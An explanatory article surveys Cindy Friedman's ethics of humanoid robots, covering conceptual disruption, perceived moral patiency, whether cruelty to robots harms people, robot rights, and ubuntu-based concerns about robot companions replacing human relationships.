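# Cindy Friedman on humanoid robots as a socially disruptive technology

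## What did Cindy Friedman study, and what is a socially disruptive technology?

Cindy Friedman is a philosopher who works on the ethics of humanoid robots, which are machines designed to look and behave like humans. In her doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots* (2025), she examined what happens when people relate to such a machine as if it were human. She does not think present-day robots can feel anything, so most of her arguments concern the people who deal with them. For example, she asks whether people harm themselves by being cruel to a robot, and whether a robot companion leaves its owner with less human company.

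Her interest in the subject goes back to the University of Pretoria in South Africa, where she wrote her master's dissertation, *The Ethics of Artificially Intelligent Sexbots* (2020). In it, she looked for conditions under which people could use sex robots without harming themselves or society. She held then that no technology is good or bad in itself, only in how people use it. Her later work is harder to reconcile with that view, since much of it deals with effects that a robot's humanlike design may have on users whatever they intend.

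### The ESDiT programme

Friedman wrote the thesis within Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year research programme of seven Dutch academic institutions that began in January 2020 with a budget of €27 million. Utrecht had chosen the theme of her project before it chose a researcher. In its advertisement for the post, reproduced in ISPR's *Job* (2020), the university asked for a study of "humanlikeness" in robots and AI, and of what would happen to the moral importance of humanity once human beings were no longer the only things that look and act human. It described two trends, humanoid robots and AI systems that take over human decisions (such as expert systems that advise doctors on coma patients), and suggested that they might soon converge. Friedman's papers deal almost entirely with the robots, so their conclusions may not apply to AI without a body.

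According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*, the programme has the broader aim of understanding how this century's new technologies challenge the concepts and values people rely on in moral thinking. Ethicists of technology usually judge a new device using a concept such as responsibility or freedom, which works as long as the device doesn't put the concept itself in doubt. But if self-driving cars make it unclear what it takes to be responsible for an accident, then any judgement about who is responsible relies on an unclear concept. In *ESDIT*, the programme's researchers at the University of Twente call for a "reflective turn", in which ethicists would examine their core concepts along with the technology and develop new ones where the old ones fail.

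### Social disruption

ESDiT's 2023 introductory book opens with the contraceptive pill. According to van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction*, earlier methods, among them Aristotle's cedar oil and the crocodile dung of ancient Egypt, never gave women a real choice about whether and when to have children. The pill did, from the 1960s on, and it increasingly separated sex from reproduction. Family sizes changed. Women could commit to long courses of study, and the proportion of women studying law and medicine rose sharply soon after unmarried women gained access to the pill. Couples could also date for longer before they married, and people began to marry later whether or not they used the pill. This last effect illustrates what "social" means here, because the pill changed society even for women who never took it.

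Van de Poel and colleagues draw on cases like this to define a social disruption as a change that stops important aspects of human society from continuing as before, and so causes disorder or upheaval. They distinguish this from the business sense of disruption, in which a new product makes older companies obsolete. They are interested in disruptions to values, institutions, norms and basic beliefs, which may affect individual people, society or nature.

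A technology usually disrupts a society together with the institutions and habits around it. The pill, for example, worked alongside other social factors, and van de Poel and colleagues reject the idea that a technology produces its effects alone. One group may feel a disruption much more than another. Whether something counts as a disruption also depends on what a society was doing before, which is one reason the programme looks beyond Western philosophy. Disruptions can be good or bad, and van de Poel and colleagues consider the pill a change for the better.

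Humanoid robots are a less clear example of a socially disruptive technology than the pill. The pill's effects are a matter of historical record, whereas Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, calls the humanoid robots of her day fairly rudimentary and writes mainly about how they may affect social life later. She studies them early because, following David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), she holds that a technology's bad effects are hard to reverse once it has become entrenched. Her claim that the robots disrupt social life is partly a forecast, but she thinks they have already disrupted concepts.

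### Conceptual disruption

A technology is conceptually disruptive when it leaves people uncertain which concept applies to a thing, or under what conditions a concept applies. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023), a chapter Friedman co-wrote for the ESDiT book, distinguishes two ways this happens. Either people have no concept that fits the new thing, or they have to choose between conflicting concepts that fit it about equally well.

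The programme's standard example of conflicting concepts is the mechanical ventilator. From the mid-twentieth century, doctors had patients whose hearts were beating but who showed no brain activity and did not respond to anything around them. These patients had some of the usual signs of life and some of the usual signs of death. Doctors needed to know whether the patients counted as dead in order to decide whether they could take organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered several options, including a new definition of death, and proposed the concept of "brain death".

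Van de Poel and colleagues use humanoid robots and voice assistants as examples of technologies that no existing concept fits. People get upset when someone kicks a robot, which would be appropriate if the robot were a person. But people also expect companies to design these products responsibly, for instance so that a female-voiced assistant doesn't encourage contempt for women by patiently accepting every insult. Nobody thinks of persons as things to be designed responsibly, so something that calls for both empathy and responsible design has no settled place among existing concepts.

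The example assumes that both responses are appropriate, as van de Poel and colleagues note in a footnote. Someone who thinks it is simply a mistake to feel distress at a kicked robot will not find a missing concept here, and van de Poel and colleagues allow that the case might then count as one of overlapping concepts. Sorting the cases therefore involves a view about how people ought to respond to robots, which is much of what the ethical debate is about.

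The same authors add a further category, "misalignment", in which a concept no longer fits people's values or their other concepts. The traditional concept of responsibility, for example, requires control. If a military drone selects its own target and hits civilians, the commander may have lacked control and the drone has no awareness of what it did, so nobody is responsible under the traditional concept. Many people find that unacceptable. Some philosophers respond by revising what "control" means, while others accept that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes tolerable. Conceptual disruption does not by itself show that a concept should change, because people may examine an old concept and find good reasons to keep it.

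### Which robots Friedman means

Researchers usually define a robot as a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and moving parts that let it act on those surroundings to carry out a task. A social robot is designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, whatever its shape. One example is Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch. A humanoid robot is designed to look and behave like a human.

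Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, places humanoid robots on a spectrum borrowed from Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology who was one of her supervisors. At one end are robots that neither look nor work like human beings, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, self-driving cars and assembly-line robots. In the middle are machines like SoftBank Robotics' Pepper, which has a face, arms and a torso but also a shiny white casing that looks nothing like skin. At the far end are robots designed to be as realistic as possible. Friedman's usual example is Hanson Robotics' Sophia, which has a highly expressive face, holds conversations and received honorary Saudi Arabian citizenship in 2017. The back of its head is transparent and shows the electronics. Friedman takes the ultimate aim of such designs to be a robot that people could mistake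 for a human being, and she wrote in 2022, and again in 2025, that no robot had achieved this.

The boundary between humanoids and other robots is less firm than the spectrum suggests. The 2022 paper excludes Pepper from the humanoid class, but the chapter Friedman co-wrote a year later includes it as a "stylized" humanoid. Her arguments are strongest for robots at the realistic end of the spectrum, so a reader who wants to apply them to a robot like Pepper would need to check each one separately. The arguments also depend on the robot engaging people socially, and a human-shaped machine that moves boxes in a factory may not hold conversations or have facial expressions.

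Friedman singles out the realistic humanoids because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to non-human things. A child who says her teddy bear is sad is anthropomorphising it. Friedman follows the researchers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who regard the tendency as an evolutionary adaptation that helped early humans recognise predators, tell friends from enemies and form alliances. Scholars long treated it as a bias or a sign of immaturity, but social roboticists design for it because people interact more easily with a machine they perceive as a social partner.

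Friedman grants that people anthropomorphise robots of every shape, but she claims that they do so much more strongly when a robot both looks and behaves like a human. She cites research by Giulio Sandini and Alessandra Sciutti, according to which the brain interprets such a robot's behaviour as if a human had produced it. She also cites Maartje de Graaf on the effect of a robot's physical presence, speech and gestures. People can respond this way while knowing that the robot is a machine, and Friedman's later arguments depend on this.

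Some evidence complicates the claim. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that very realistic robots would cause unease or revulsion, now called the "uncanny valley" effect. Friedman notes that studies of it have given inconsistent results and that familiarity may weaken it. Strong attachment also occurs without a human form. In Japan, owners held funerals for Sony's dog-shaped AIBO robots after Sony stopped supporting the older models. Attachment may not even require a body. Nyholm and colleagues observe that people anthropomorphise chatbots simply because chatbots talk, and they recall the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who told the press that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person. A humanlike body probably strengthens the response but isn't necessary for it. Friedman's arguments may therefore extend to AI companions, the conversational systems that people use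 for friendship, romance or emotional support, but only if they depend on the response and not on the body.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Much of the dispute about robots depends on the distinction between moral agents and moral patients, which Nyholm and colleagues take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for what it does. A moral patient can be wronged, so others owe it consideration for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, because it can be wronged but cannot do wrong.

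Floridi thinks robots can be agents but not patients. Others think they could be both, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks they can be neither, because they lack consciousness and feeling. Friedman added the term "perceived moral patient" to this debate, for something that people respond to as if it could be wronged, whether or not it can. In her view, today's robots are only perceived moral patients. The term lets her discuss how people treat robots without first settling whether a machine could be conscious.

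### The thesis, the papers and the talks

In her thesis, a collection of papers, Friedman asks how relating to humanoid robots as if they were human affects people's interactions with the robots, and how it affects the people themselves. She then asks how the answers can guide responsible decisions about making and deploying these robots. Her original project was narrower. Her earlier profile on the programme's site, 4TU's *Cindy Friedman*, describes a study of how humanlike robots may lead people to question what it means to be human, especially with regard to moral status. That is now one of several themes in the thesis.

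Her main publications on humanoid and social robots are:

- December 2020: *Human-robot moral relations* (2020), a conference paper on how people who mistreat robots may harm themselves.
- June 2022: *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, an article on the loss of human relations from the standpoint of ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition.
- 2022: *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots* (2022), a conference paper in favour of rights such as freedom from violence, for the sake of human society.
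- 2022: *Emotional Embodiment in Humanoid Sex and Love Robots*, a book chapter with Nyholm and the philosopher Lily Frank.
- September 2023: *Social Robots and Society*, the co-written chapter in the ESDiT book.
- 21 March 2025: *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, the doctoral thesis.
- 28 March 2025: *Artefacts of Change*, an article on how humanoid robots may alter people's relations with technology, with one another and with themselves.

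Friedman very probably wrote the 2020 paper while she was in Pretoria. It came out in December 2020 and is in the University of Pretoria's repository under the philosophy department. Utrecht planned its interviews for the last week of September 2020 and wanted the new researcher to start by 1 January 2021 at the latest. The idea of the perceived moral patient would then predate her work for ESDiT.

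Friedman also presented parts of this work in person. On 14 May 2021, she, Frank and Nyholm gave a talk at a workshop in Tübingen, Germany, titled *Emotional embodiment in humanoid sex and love robots* (2021), which is also the title of the 2022 chapter. The paper on negative rights is from the 2022 Robophilosophy conference. While still a doctoral candidate, she was a guest on the philosophy podcast The Philosopher's Nest, in the episode *Cindy Friedman on Humanoid Robots and Ubuntu Ethics*. *Artefacts of Change* appears to be her latest publication. In it she cites another piece with Nyholm, then forthcoming, in connection with the proposal that people should consider both a robot's properties and how they relate to it when classifying it.

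## Why would it matter how people treat a robot that cannot feel?

If a robot feels nothing, kicking it doesn't hurt it, so anyone who thinks the kick is wrong needs another reason. Nyholm and colleagues sort the philosophical views on whether robots can be moral patients into four groups.

The most familiar view is that a being's moral status depends on its properties, such as consciousness or feeling. Joanna Bryson, Thomas Metzinger, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that engineers might one day build robots with such properties, and that people would then owe those robots moral consideration. Bryson concludes that nobody should build such robots.

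John Danaher thinks it is enough for a robot to imitate these properties. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as beings with moral status do, people should give it moral consideration without first establishing whether it has a mind. Nyholm and colleagues describe this as a kind of ethical Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation.

Robert Sparrow is interested in what robots symbolise. He and Kathleen Richardson think, for example, that sex with a robot shaped like a woman will almost inevitably represent ideas associated with rape culture, whatever the robot is like.

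Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel hold the relational view that a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it and whether they welcome it into the moral community. Chris Wareham defends a version of this view based on ubuntu. Janina Loh adds that someone who treats a robot as a friend shows a capability, not a shortcoming.

Vincent Müller considers such views deeply misguided. A person who damages a robot may wrong its owner, especially if the owner is attached to it, but in his view nobody can wrong the robot itself, any more than they can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

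Friedman agrees with Müller about today's robots, which she regards as only perceived moral patients. But she thinks people may still have a moral reason not to mistreat them.

### Friedman's argument

In her 2020 paper, Friedman looks for the moral patients among the humans instead of the robots, and distinguishes three ways in which a person can be one. People can act on each other through a robot, as when someone programs a care robot to frighten a patient. A robot's actions can affect a person directly, for instance if it drops the patient. Finally, people can be the patients of their own actions towards a robot, and this is the possibility she defends. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

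1. People perceive social robots as conscious, although the robots are not.
2. Because of this, a person who treats a robot immorally may suffer moral harm.
3. Someone who suffers moral harm from an action is a patient of that action.
4. So a person who mistreats a robot may be both the agent and the patient of the same action, while the robot is only a perceived patient.

The argument calls the treatment "immoral" before showing that it harms anyone. It can avoid being circular by using "immoral" to mean treatment that would be wrong if the robot had moral status.

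The third step is more debatable because it treats harm as enough to make someone a moral patient, and harming someone isn't always wronging them. Many people would say that a heavy smoker harms himself without wronging himself. Friedman's conclusion therefore depends on people having duties to themselves. Kant thought they did, and he classed cruelty to animals as a breach of a person's duty to himself, but many philosophers doubt that such duties exist.

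The 2020 argument already combines properties and relations to some extent, as Friedman and Nyholm later proposed. In that argument, people cannot wrong the robot because it cannot feel, but mistreating it might still matter because of how people relate to it.

In her 2022 paper, Friedman used similar reasoning to argue that humanoid robots should have negative rights, such as freedom from violence and discrimination. She argues that because people relate to these robots in a humanlike way, those who treat them immorally may damage their own "moral fibre" and, collectively, society's. Rights would discourage such treatment. She would grant these rights at least for the sake of human beings, whether or not the robots also deserve them.

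The case for legal protection is stronger if mistreating robots harms society and not only the person who does it, because many people think the law should let adults harm themselves but not each other. This argument also requires stronger evidence, because Friedman has to show that mistreating robots leads people to treat each other worse.

### A man who beats his robot

Suppose a man owns a humanoid robot and beats it at home whenever he is angry. It flinches and cries out, but he knows that it feels nothing, and nobody else ever finds out. The views above differ on whom he wrongs.

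| View | Whom does the man wrong? |
|---|---|
| Properties | Nobody. If the robot could suffer, he would wrong the robot. |
| Imitation (Danaher) | The robot, but only if it consistently behaves like a being with moral status. Flinching and crying out are probably not enough. |
| Symbolism (Sparrow) | Perhaps nobody, but he acts viciously and deserves criticism. |
| Relations (Coeckelbergh, Gunkel) | Possibly the robot, if people have come to treat it as a member of the moral community. |
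| Müller | Nobody. If the robot belonged to his daughter, he might wrong her. |
| Friedman in 2020 | Possibly himself. |
| Friedman in 2022 | Possibly other people too, if the beatings make him treat them worse. |

Both of Friedman's answers depend on what the beatings do to the man. If he would be exactly the same person without them, she has no grounds for saying that he harmed himself or put anyone else at risk.

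### Does cruelty to robots damage character?

Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought only rationally autonomous beings have moral status, so people have no duties to a dog even though it can suffer. But he also thought cruelty to animals makes a person harder towards humans, so a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work damages the humane feelings he ought to show other people.

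Flattery defends a version of this argument in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, and lists Friedman among its supporters. His version covers robots that look and behave like sentient beings. The argument's first premise is that people who regularly treat such robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly. The second is that people ought to avoid things that have this effect, so they ought not to treat the robots badly. Few would dispute the second premise, which is a moral principle, so most of the disagreement is about the first, which is empirical.

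One objection is that animals suffer and robots don't. Flattery replies that Kant's argument was about the effect on the person and gave no weight to the dog's suffering in itself. Paula Sweeney's better objection is that someone who kicks a dog believes it feels pain, whereas someone who smashes a robot believes it doesn't. A habit of smashing things one believes can't feel might never carry over to people.

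Flattery answers that people's moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what they believe about it. He cites workshops in which the researcher Kate Darling gave groups of people robot baby dinosaurs called Pleos to play with for about forty-five minutes. She then told them to punish the robots, which they were reluctant to do, and afterwards to destroy them, which everyone refused to do even though they knew the robots weren't sentient. Flattery worries that people who regularly suppress such reactions will weaken them. People rely on the same reactions with each other, because they don't have time to deliberate about every encounter.

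The workshops are fairly good evidence that the reactions occur, but they don't show that suppressing the reactions weakens them, or that any weakening would carry over to how people respond to humans. Surgeons get used to cutting into people without generally becoming cruel, so it seems possible to become hardened in one setting only.

Flattery acknowledges that he knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. He relies on two comparisons:

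- **Violent video games.** A 2020 resolution of the American Psychological Association associates these games with more aggression and less empathy, but other studies find no link to aggression, and nobody has established that the games cause real-world violence. Flattery points out that no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether players go on to assault someone.
- **Cruelty to animals.** Flattery considers this the closer comparison, because animals and robots both have bodies. Studies support a link between violence towards animals and violence towards people, but they don't establish which causes which, and a lack of empathy could explain both. Flattery replies that abusing animals might still entrench that lack of empathy.

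This evidence makes the premise plausible but does not prove it. It also gives some reason to be cautious about extending Friedman's argument to AI companions. If robots are more like animals than like video game characters partly because they have bodies, then insulting a chatbot may be closer to mistreating a video game character, and the evidence on video games is more disputed.

### Cruelty as a sign of bad character

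Sparrow thinks the dispute about whether fantasy affects behaviour is too entrenched for robot ethics to depend on it. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes a man who owns a black robot butler and a white one. The man is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong. He thinks they could be right even if the man's behaviour towards people never changed, because virtue ethics is concerned with a person's character, including what he feels and enjoys. Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.

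Sparrow doesn't think kindness to a robot reflects well on anyone, however. In his view, someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats isn't doing anything admirable. He explains the difference by arguing that virtue, unlike vice, requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A person with practical wisdom would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness. For example, a bungled attempt at murder is still nearly as bad as murder, whereas hopelessly incompetent help makes people doubt that the helper meant well. Sparrow allows that kindness to a robot might be virtuous if someone had reasonably mistaken it for a real animal.

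Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires knowledge too. Someone who sets out to do harm has to know what would count as harm and how to cause it, so if misunderstanding the world is an obstacle to virtue, it should also be an obstacle to vice. He also suggests that a person who knows full well that a robot is a machine could practise kindness on it in order to be kinder to people later, although he doubts that practising kindness can be neatly separated from being kind.

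The suggestion about practice seems the more damaging to Sparrow, because a person who practises on a robot isn't confused about anything. Sparrow could accept that such practice works and still deny that it is kindness. He says the case for designing robots to encourage kindness might be good if behaviour towards robots does carry over to people.

In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge as Sparrow describes. They gave 146 adults in the United States short written accounts of how someone had treated a robot. The accounts covered ten levels of behaviour, from the least to the most morally permissible. Participants rated the person's virtue and whether the action was permissible. If Sparrow were right, cruelty should have lowered the virtue ratings more than equally strong kindness raised them. But the curve that best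 fitted the ratings was symmetrical, so the study did not confirm the asymmetry.

This result doesn't deserve much weight, for two reasons. Answers to the three questions about permissibility were inconsistent with each other, with a reliability score of 0.288 when researchers usually want at least 0.7, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. Sparrow is also making a claim about how people ought to judge, which a survey of how they do judge can't refute.

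Even if Sparrow is right, his account can't replace the premise Friedman needs. He argues that cruelty to a robot reveals a bad character, while her argument requires the cruelty to damage the person's character. If the man with the humanoid robot was already cruel when he bought it, Sparrow can still criticise him, but Friedman can't say that he harmed himself unless the beatings made him worse.

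### How people judge the abuse of robots

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse towards a human or a robot. Participants rated how acceptable, abusive and violent the behaviour was, and whether the abuser intended harm. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human and robot victims. However, they considered it more immoral for a robot to fight back than for a human, according to Sentience Institute's research summary, *the moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*.

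People may have fewer qualms about harming a robot when they do the harm themselves. In an earlier experiment modeled on Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, Bartneck and Hu asked participants to give a robot electric shocks. Their paper, *Exploring the abuse of robots*, reports that people were less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

These experiments support Friedman's claim that people respond to robots as perceived moral patients, at least to some degree, but they don't test whether this response changes how people later treat humans. A viewer could condemn the abuse in every clip from the 2020 study and still correctly believe that it made the abusers no more dangerous to people.

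### Does the argument apply only to humanoids?

In her thesis, Friedman claims that people's strong response to humanoids raises ethical issues unique to those robots. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that perceived moral patiency is one of these issues. It analyzes 1,395 stories by 465 people about how humans might treat social robots morally or immorally. The stories contained 36 forms of perceived moral patiency, and all but one were about equally common for robots shaped like humans, animals and machines. The exception was most likely with humanlike robots, possibly because people attribute states they value in themselves to a machine that resembles them.

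The stories were about imagined encounters, so they don't show how strongly people would react to a real robot. Flattery cites a 2009 study by Laurel Riek and colleagues in which people who watched videos of robots being treated harshly felt more empathy for the humanlike ones. The human form may therefore strengthen the reaction even if it isn't needed to produce it. But the Pleos were robot dinosaurs, and Flattery deliberately includes animal-like robots in his argument. If the reason for protecting humanoids is that people damage themselves by suppressing sympathy, then a convincing robot dog probably deserves some protection too.

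Friedman has a better case for treating humanoids separately when it comes to discrimination. It is hard to see how anyone could act out racial contempt on a robot with no humanlike features, and Sparrow's example of the two butlers works only because the robots represent people of different races. A right to freedom from discrimination might therefore make sense for humanoids alone, while a right to freedom from violence would be harder to restrict to them.

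### A right, a duty or a law?

Even if cruelty to robots damages character, it doesn't follow that robots should have rights. Flattery uses "rights" broadly, for any protection that a society's laws or firmly held norms give a being. In that sense, a humanoid robot would have a right if the law forbade people to beat it. John-Stewart Gordon objects that the robot would still have no moral claim under such an arrangement, and Gunkel complains that it makes robots mere instruments for the good of humans. Flattery replies that these critics ignore the argument's premise that robots can't have moral claims.

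This is a fair answer to Gunkel, but it doesn't explain why anyone should speak of robots having rights. People could have a duty to themselves or to each other not to be cruel to robots. The law could enforce that duty without giving robots rights, just as it can forbid owners to demolish historic houses even though the houses have no rights.

The choice between a right and a duty could make a practical difference. In 2015 Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking its robot dog, Spot, to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers called this cruel. A right to freedom from violence might rule out such a test on a humanoid, while a duty to avoid cruelty might not, since the employee presumably took no pleasure in hurting anything. The duty seems to fit the argument better if the concern is the effect on human character.

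Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, reach a similar conclusion from virtue ethics. They think social robots deserve moral consideration because relationships with them give people real opportunities to develop virtues and vices. But they argue that rights are neither the only nor the best way to express that consideration.

A law would also have to settle what people may do in private. Property law already protects a robot from everyone except its owner. A law based on damage to character would also apply to the owner, as laws against animal cruelty do. Kamil Mamak, whose 2022 work Flattery discusses, is concerned with public violence towards robots and the discomfort it causes. He doesn't think the law should ban private violence, so he presumably wouldn't want it to stop the man in the example. Friedman's reasoning applies to the man as much in private as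 in public, and perhaps more, since in private he can mistreat the robot every day without anyone objecting.

Flattery considers the worry that the argument for a law protecting robots would justify too many other laws. Drinking and stressful jobs such as policing may also make people treat each other worse, but hardly anyone wants to ban them for that reason. He replies that the argument supports protecting only some robots, and he leaves open how much morality the law should enforce.

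He is more troubled that people choose to make these robots. If robots that seem sentient put humans at risk, a society that builds them and gives them rights is managing a danger it could have avoided. Flattery concludes that supporters of the argument should, other things being equal, want designers to minimise the appearance of sentience. Making a robot's circuits visible would not be enough, because people can react to its behaviour even when they know exactly what it is. By that standard, the transparent back of Sophia's head does little to reduce the risk.

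Nyholm has argued separately that companies should avoid making humanoid robots unless they bring a clear and morally significant benefit, for example in therapy. Flattery allows similar exceptions, such as a healthcare robot that could not do its job without some features that make it seem sentient. Whether to build a humanoid therefore depends partly on how much good it can do as a carer or companion.

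## Can a robot be a friend, partner or carer, and what is lost if it replaces a person?

The documentary *Hi, AI* (2019) follows Chuck, a Texan who is trying to start a romantic relationship with Harmony, a humanoid sex robot. They have coffee together in the morning, sit by a campfire and go on a road trip. Friedman opens her 2022 paper with the couple. She asks what Chuck loses by having a robot where he might have had a human partner, and answers from the standpoint of ubuntu. Her arguments about mistreating robots don't apply to him, because he isn't cruel to Harmony.

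### Ubuntu

"Ubuntu" is a Zulu word often translated as "humanness", though it has no exact English equivalent. A related Zulu saying, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, means roughly that a person is a person through other persons. People have used the idea to describe the outlook of precolonial African societies, and political movements in Zimbabwe and South Africa drew on it to build a new identity. Friedman uses it as a philosophical theory about how people can improve their character.

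According to this theory, people become more fully human, in a moral sense, by showing traits such as compassion, generosity and hospitality in relationships where people depend on each other. A selfish man is still a human being, and others still owe him decent treatment, but he has not become fully human. The philosopher Augustine Shutte calls becoming more fully human our "deepest moral obligation", and thinks people fulfil it by entering more and more deeply into community with others.

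### Friedman's argument

Friedman sets out two premises and a conclusion, and then adds a claim about time and one about duty:

1. People become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. People cannot have humane relations with humanoid robots.
3. So people cannot become more fully human through relations with humanoid robots.
4. People have limited time for social relationships, so relations with robots may crowd out relations with people.
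5. People have a moral obligation to become more fully human, so this crowding out is morally concerning.

Friedman uses "crowding out" to mean individual cases in which someone regularly spends time with a robot and therefore sees much less of other people. She considers it a remote possibility that robots will replace human contact for everyone.

Friedman adopts the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's idea that humane relations have three features, and she thinks relations with robots lack all of them.

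- **Equality.** Harmony is not a member of the human species and lacks capacities such as love, moral thought and personal autonomy. People also made it for their own use. Friedman adds Nyholm's point that friends need equal moral standing, which robots don't have.
- **Reciprocity.** Chuck may come to care for Harmony, but Harmony only simulates caring for him.
- **Solidarity.** This involves investing affection and emotion in others, and Harmony has none to invest. Friedman also doubts that something non-human could understand what it means to be human well enough to identify with a person.

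### Does the conclusion follow?

The first premise, as Friedman states it in her heading, is too weak to support her conclusion. People get fit through running, and nobody can run in a swimming pool, but people can still get fit in one. She needs the claim that people become more fully human *only* through humane relations with other human beings. She does say this when she explains the premise, but it is a much stronger claim. Someone could accept that human relationships are the main source of moral growth without accepting that they are the only one.

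The premise about robots has a different problem, which is that "humane relations" can be defined in two ways. If they are by definition relations between humans, Harmony is ruled out simply because it isn't human, and Friedman's discussion of love and autonomy adds nothing. If they are any relations that have equality, reciprocity and solidarity, the discussion matters a great deal, but a future robot might qualify, and Friedman would need a further reason to say that only human partners will do.

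Her reasons for excluding robots would not all survive such a change:

| Reason why a robot falls short | Would it lapse if robots gained human capacities? |
|---|---|
| It cannot love, reason or think morally. | Yes |
| It only simulates care. | Yes, if it came to feel care |
| It has no emotions to invest in others. | Yes, if it came to have them |
| It doesn't understand what it means to be human. | Perhaps |
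| Its moral standing is lower than a person's. | Perhaps, though the law might still treat it as property |
| People made it for their own use. | No |
| It doesn't belong to the human species. | No |

Friedman leaves this question open because she writes only about current robots, but it also matters for relations between people. A woman who nurses her father through advanced dementia may get no care or understanding back, yet it would be strange to deny that looking after him can make her more fully human. On humans who lack the usual capacities, Friedman replies that all humans share organic features that enable them to develop such capacities. That may explain why the father counts as human, but it doesn't make the relationship reciprocal. To count the relationship as humane, Friedman probably has to rely on his being human, and therefore on the definition.

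Friedman also says that she will neither defend nor criticise ubuntu, but start from it. Her conclusion therefore depends on accepting ubuntu. She gives someone who thinks a hermit can be as good as anyone else no reason to change their mind, although they might still worry that Chuck will be lonely.

### Robots as friends

Danaher thinks robots could be friends. According to Friedman, he takes equality between friends to mean similar powers or capacities, and he sees no technological reason why robots could never have these, though he grants that today's robots are subservient to people. His view that behaviour is enough for moral status also suggests a reply to the objection that robots cannot reciprocate friendship, since people can judge whether a human friend cares about them only by the friend's behaviour. This reply is less convincing for present-day robots, because people know a good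 deal about how engineers produce their behaviour.

Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, reaches a conclusion close to Friedman's without using ubuntu. Building on Aristotle, she argues that friends must love each other and recognise each other as friends, and that current robots can do neither. But she thinks some people have "quasi-friendships" with robots, which look like friendships because the two can exchange gifts and kind words and spend time together. She holds that users who believe the friendship is real are deluded and those who only imagine it are playing a game, but she considers neither inherently bad. She thinks quasi-friendships may have significant value for some people, though less than human friendships, and that an ideal life would not include them. On this view, a lonely person could be better off with a robot than with nobody.

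Ubuntu itself does not clearly rule out robot friends. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) argue that Klara, a sick girl's robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, would be a person by the standards of ubuntu, because she becomes part of a human community and is loyal and kind to the people in it. She would not need to be sentient. They contrast her with Adam, a sentient and highly intelligent robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*. Adam reports one of his owners for lying in court and gives their money to charity. He never becomes part of their community, so on this account he isn't a person.

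If Klara is a person, and people become persons through other persons, then Josie could presumably become more fully human through Klara. If Klara feels nothing, Friedman would have to deny this. The disagreement is about whether reciprocity requires feeling or only the right conduct. The three authors favour conduct, citing Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley, who argue that what matters in care is the carer's expressive behaviour, not what the carer feels.

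However, the two papers don't disagree about Harmony. Jecker and Atuire say today's robots are not like Klara, and that people should save a human before a robot, all else being equal. They also accept that social robots can damage human relationships, particularly when companies design them for profit, but they think better design could prevent this.

### Robots as lovers

Friedman returned to Chuck in her 2022 chapter with Nyholm and Frank in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, edited by Loh and Loh (2023). The chapter adds that Chuck eventually decided the relationship wasn't for him. This makes him a weaker example of crowding out, since Harmony replaced a possible human partner only for a while.

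The chapter is about "emotional embodiment", the connection between a robot's human form and the intimate emotions people feel towards it. Friedman, Nyholm and Frank set out opposing answers to several questions and deliberately avoid taking sides. One question is how people should treat a robot that simulates emotion, and the positions on it are much the same as in the debate about cruelty.

One question is whether love loses its value when its object feels nothing. Janina Loh, who welcomes such attachments as part of human diversity, thinks it doesn't, even for a woman who says she is in a relationship with a Boeing 737-800. Catrin Misselhorn disagrees. She discusses a scene in which Chuck tells the robot Harmony that he was sexually abused as a child, and Harmony can't respond as a human partner should. Misselhorn thinks Chuck is treating himself as a thing that doesn't need recognition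 from another person.

This seems too harsh. Someone who writes about abuse in a diary isn't treating himself as a thing, and he may find it easier to tell a person afterwards. Misselhorn could reply that a diary doesn't pretend to listen. The chapter also describes a more modest worry, that people who use up their emotions on robots may miss richer relationships with humans. This resembles Friedman's concern about crowding out, but the limited resource is emotion instead of time.

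The chapter also discusses whether humanlike sex robots are disrespectful to human beings. David Levy, an early advocate of love and sex with robots, focuses on what users want and suggests that designers make the robots as attractive to them as possible. Kathleen Richardson objects that this approach treats a partner's mind as unimportant, and that the robots encourage people to see women as sexual objects.

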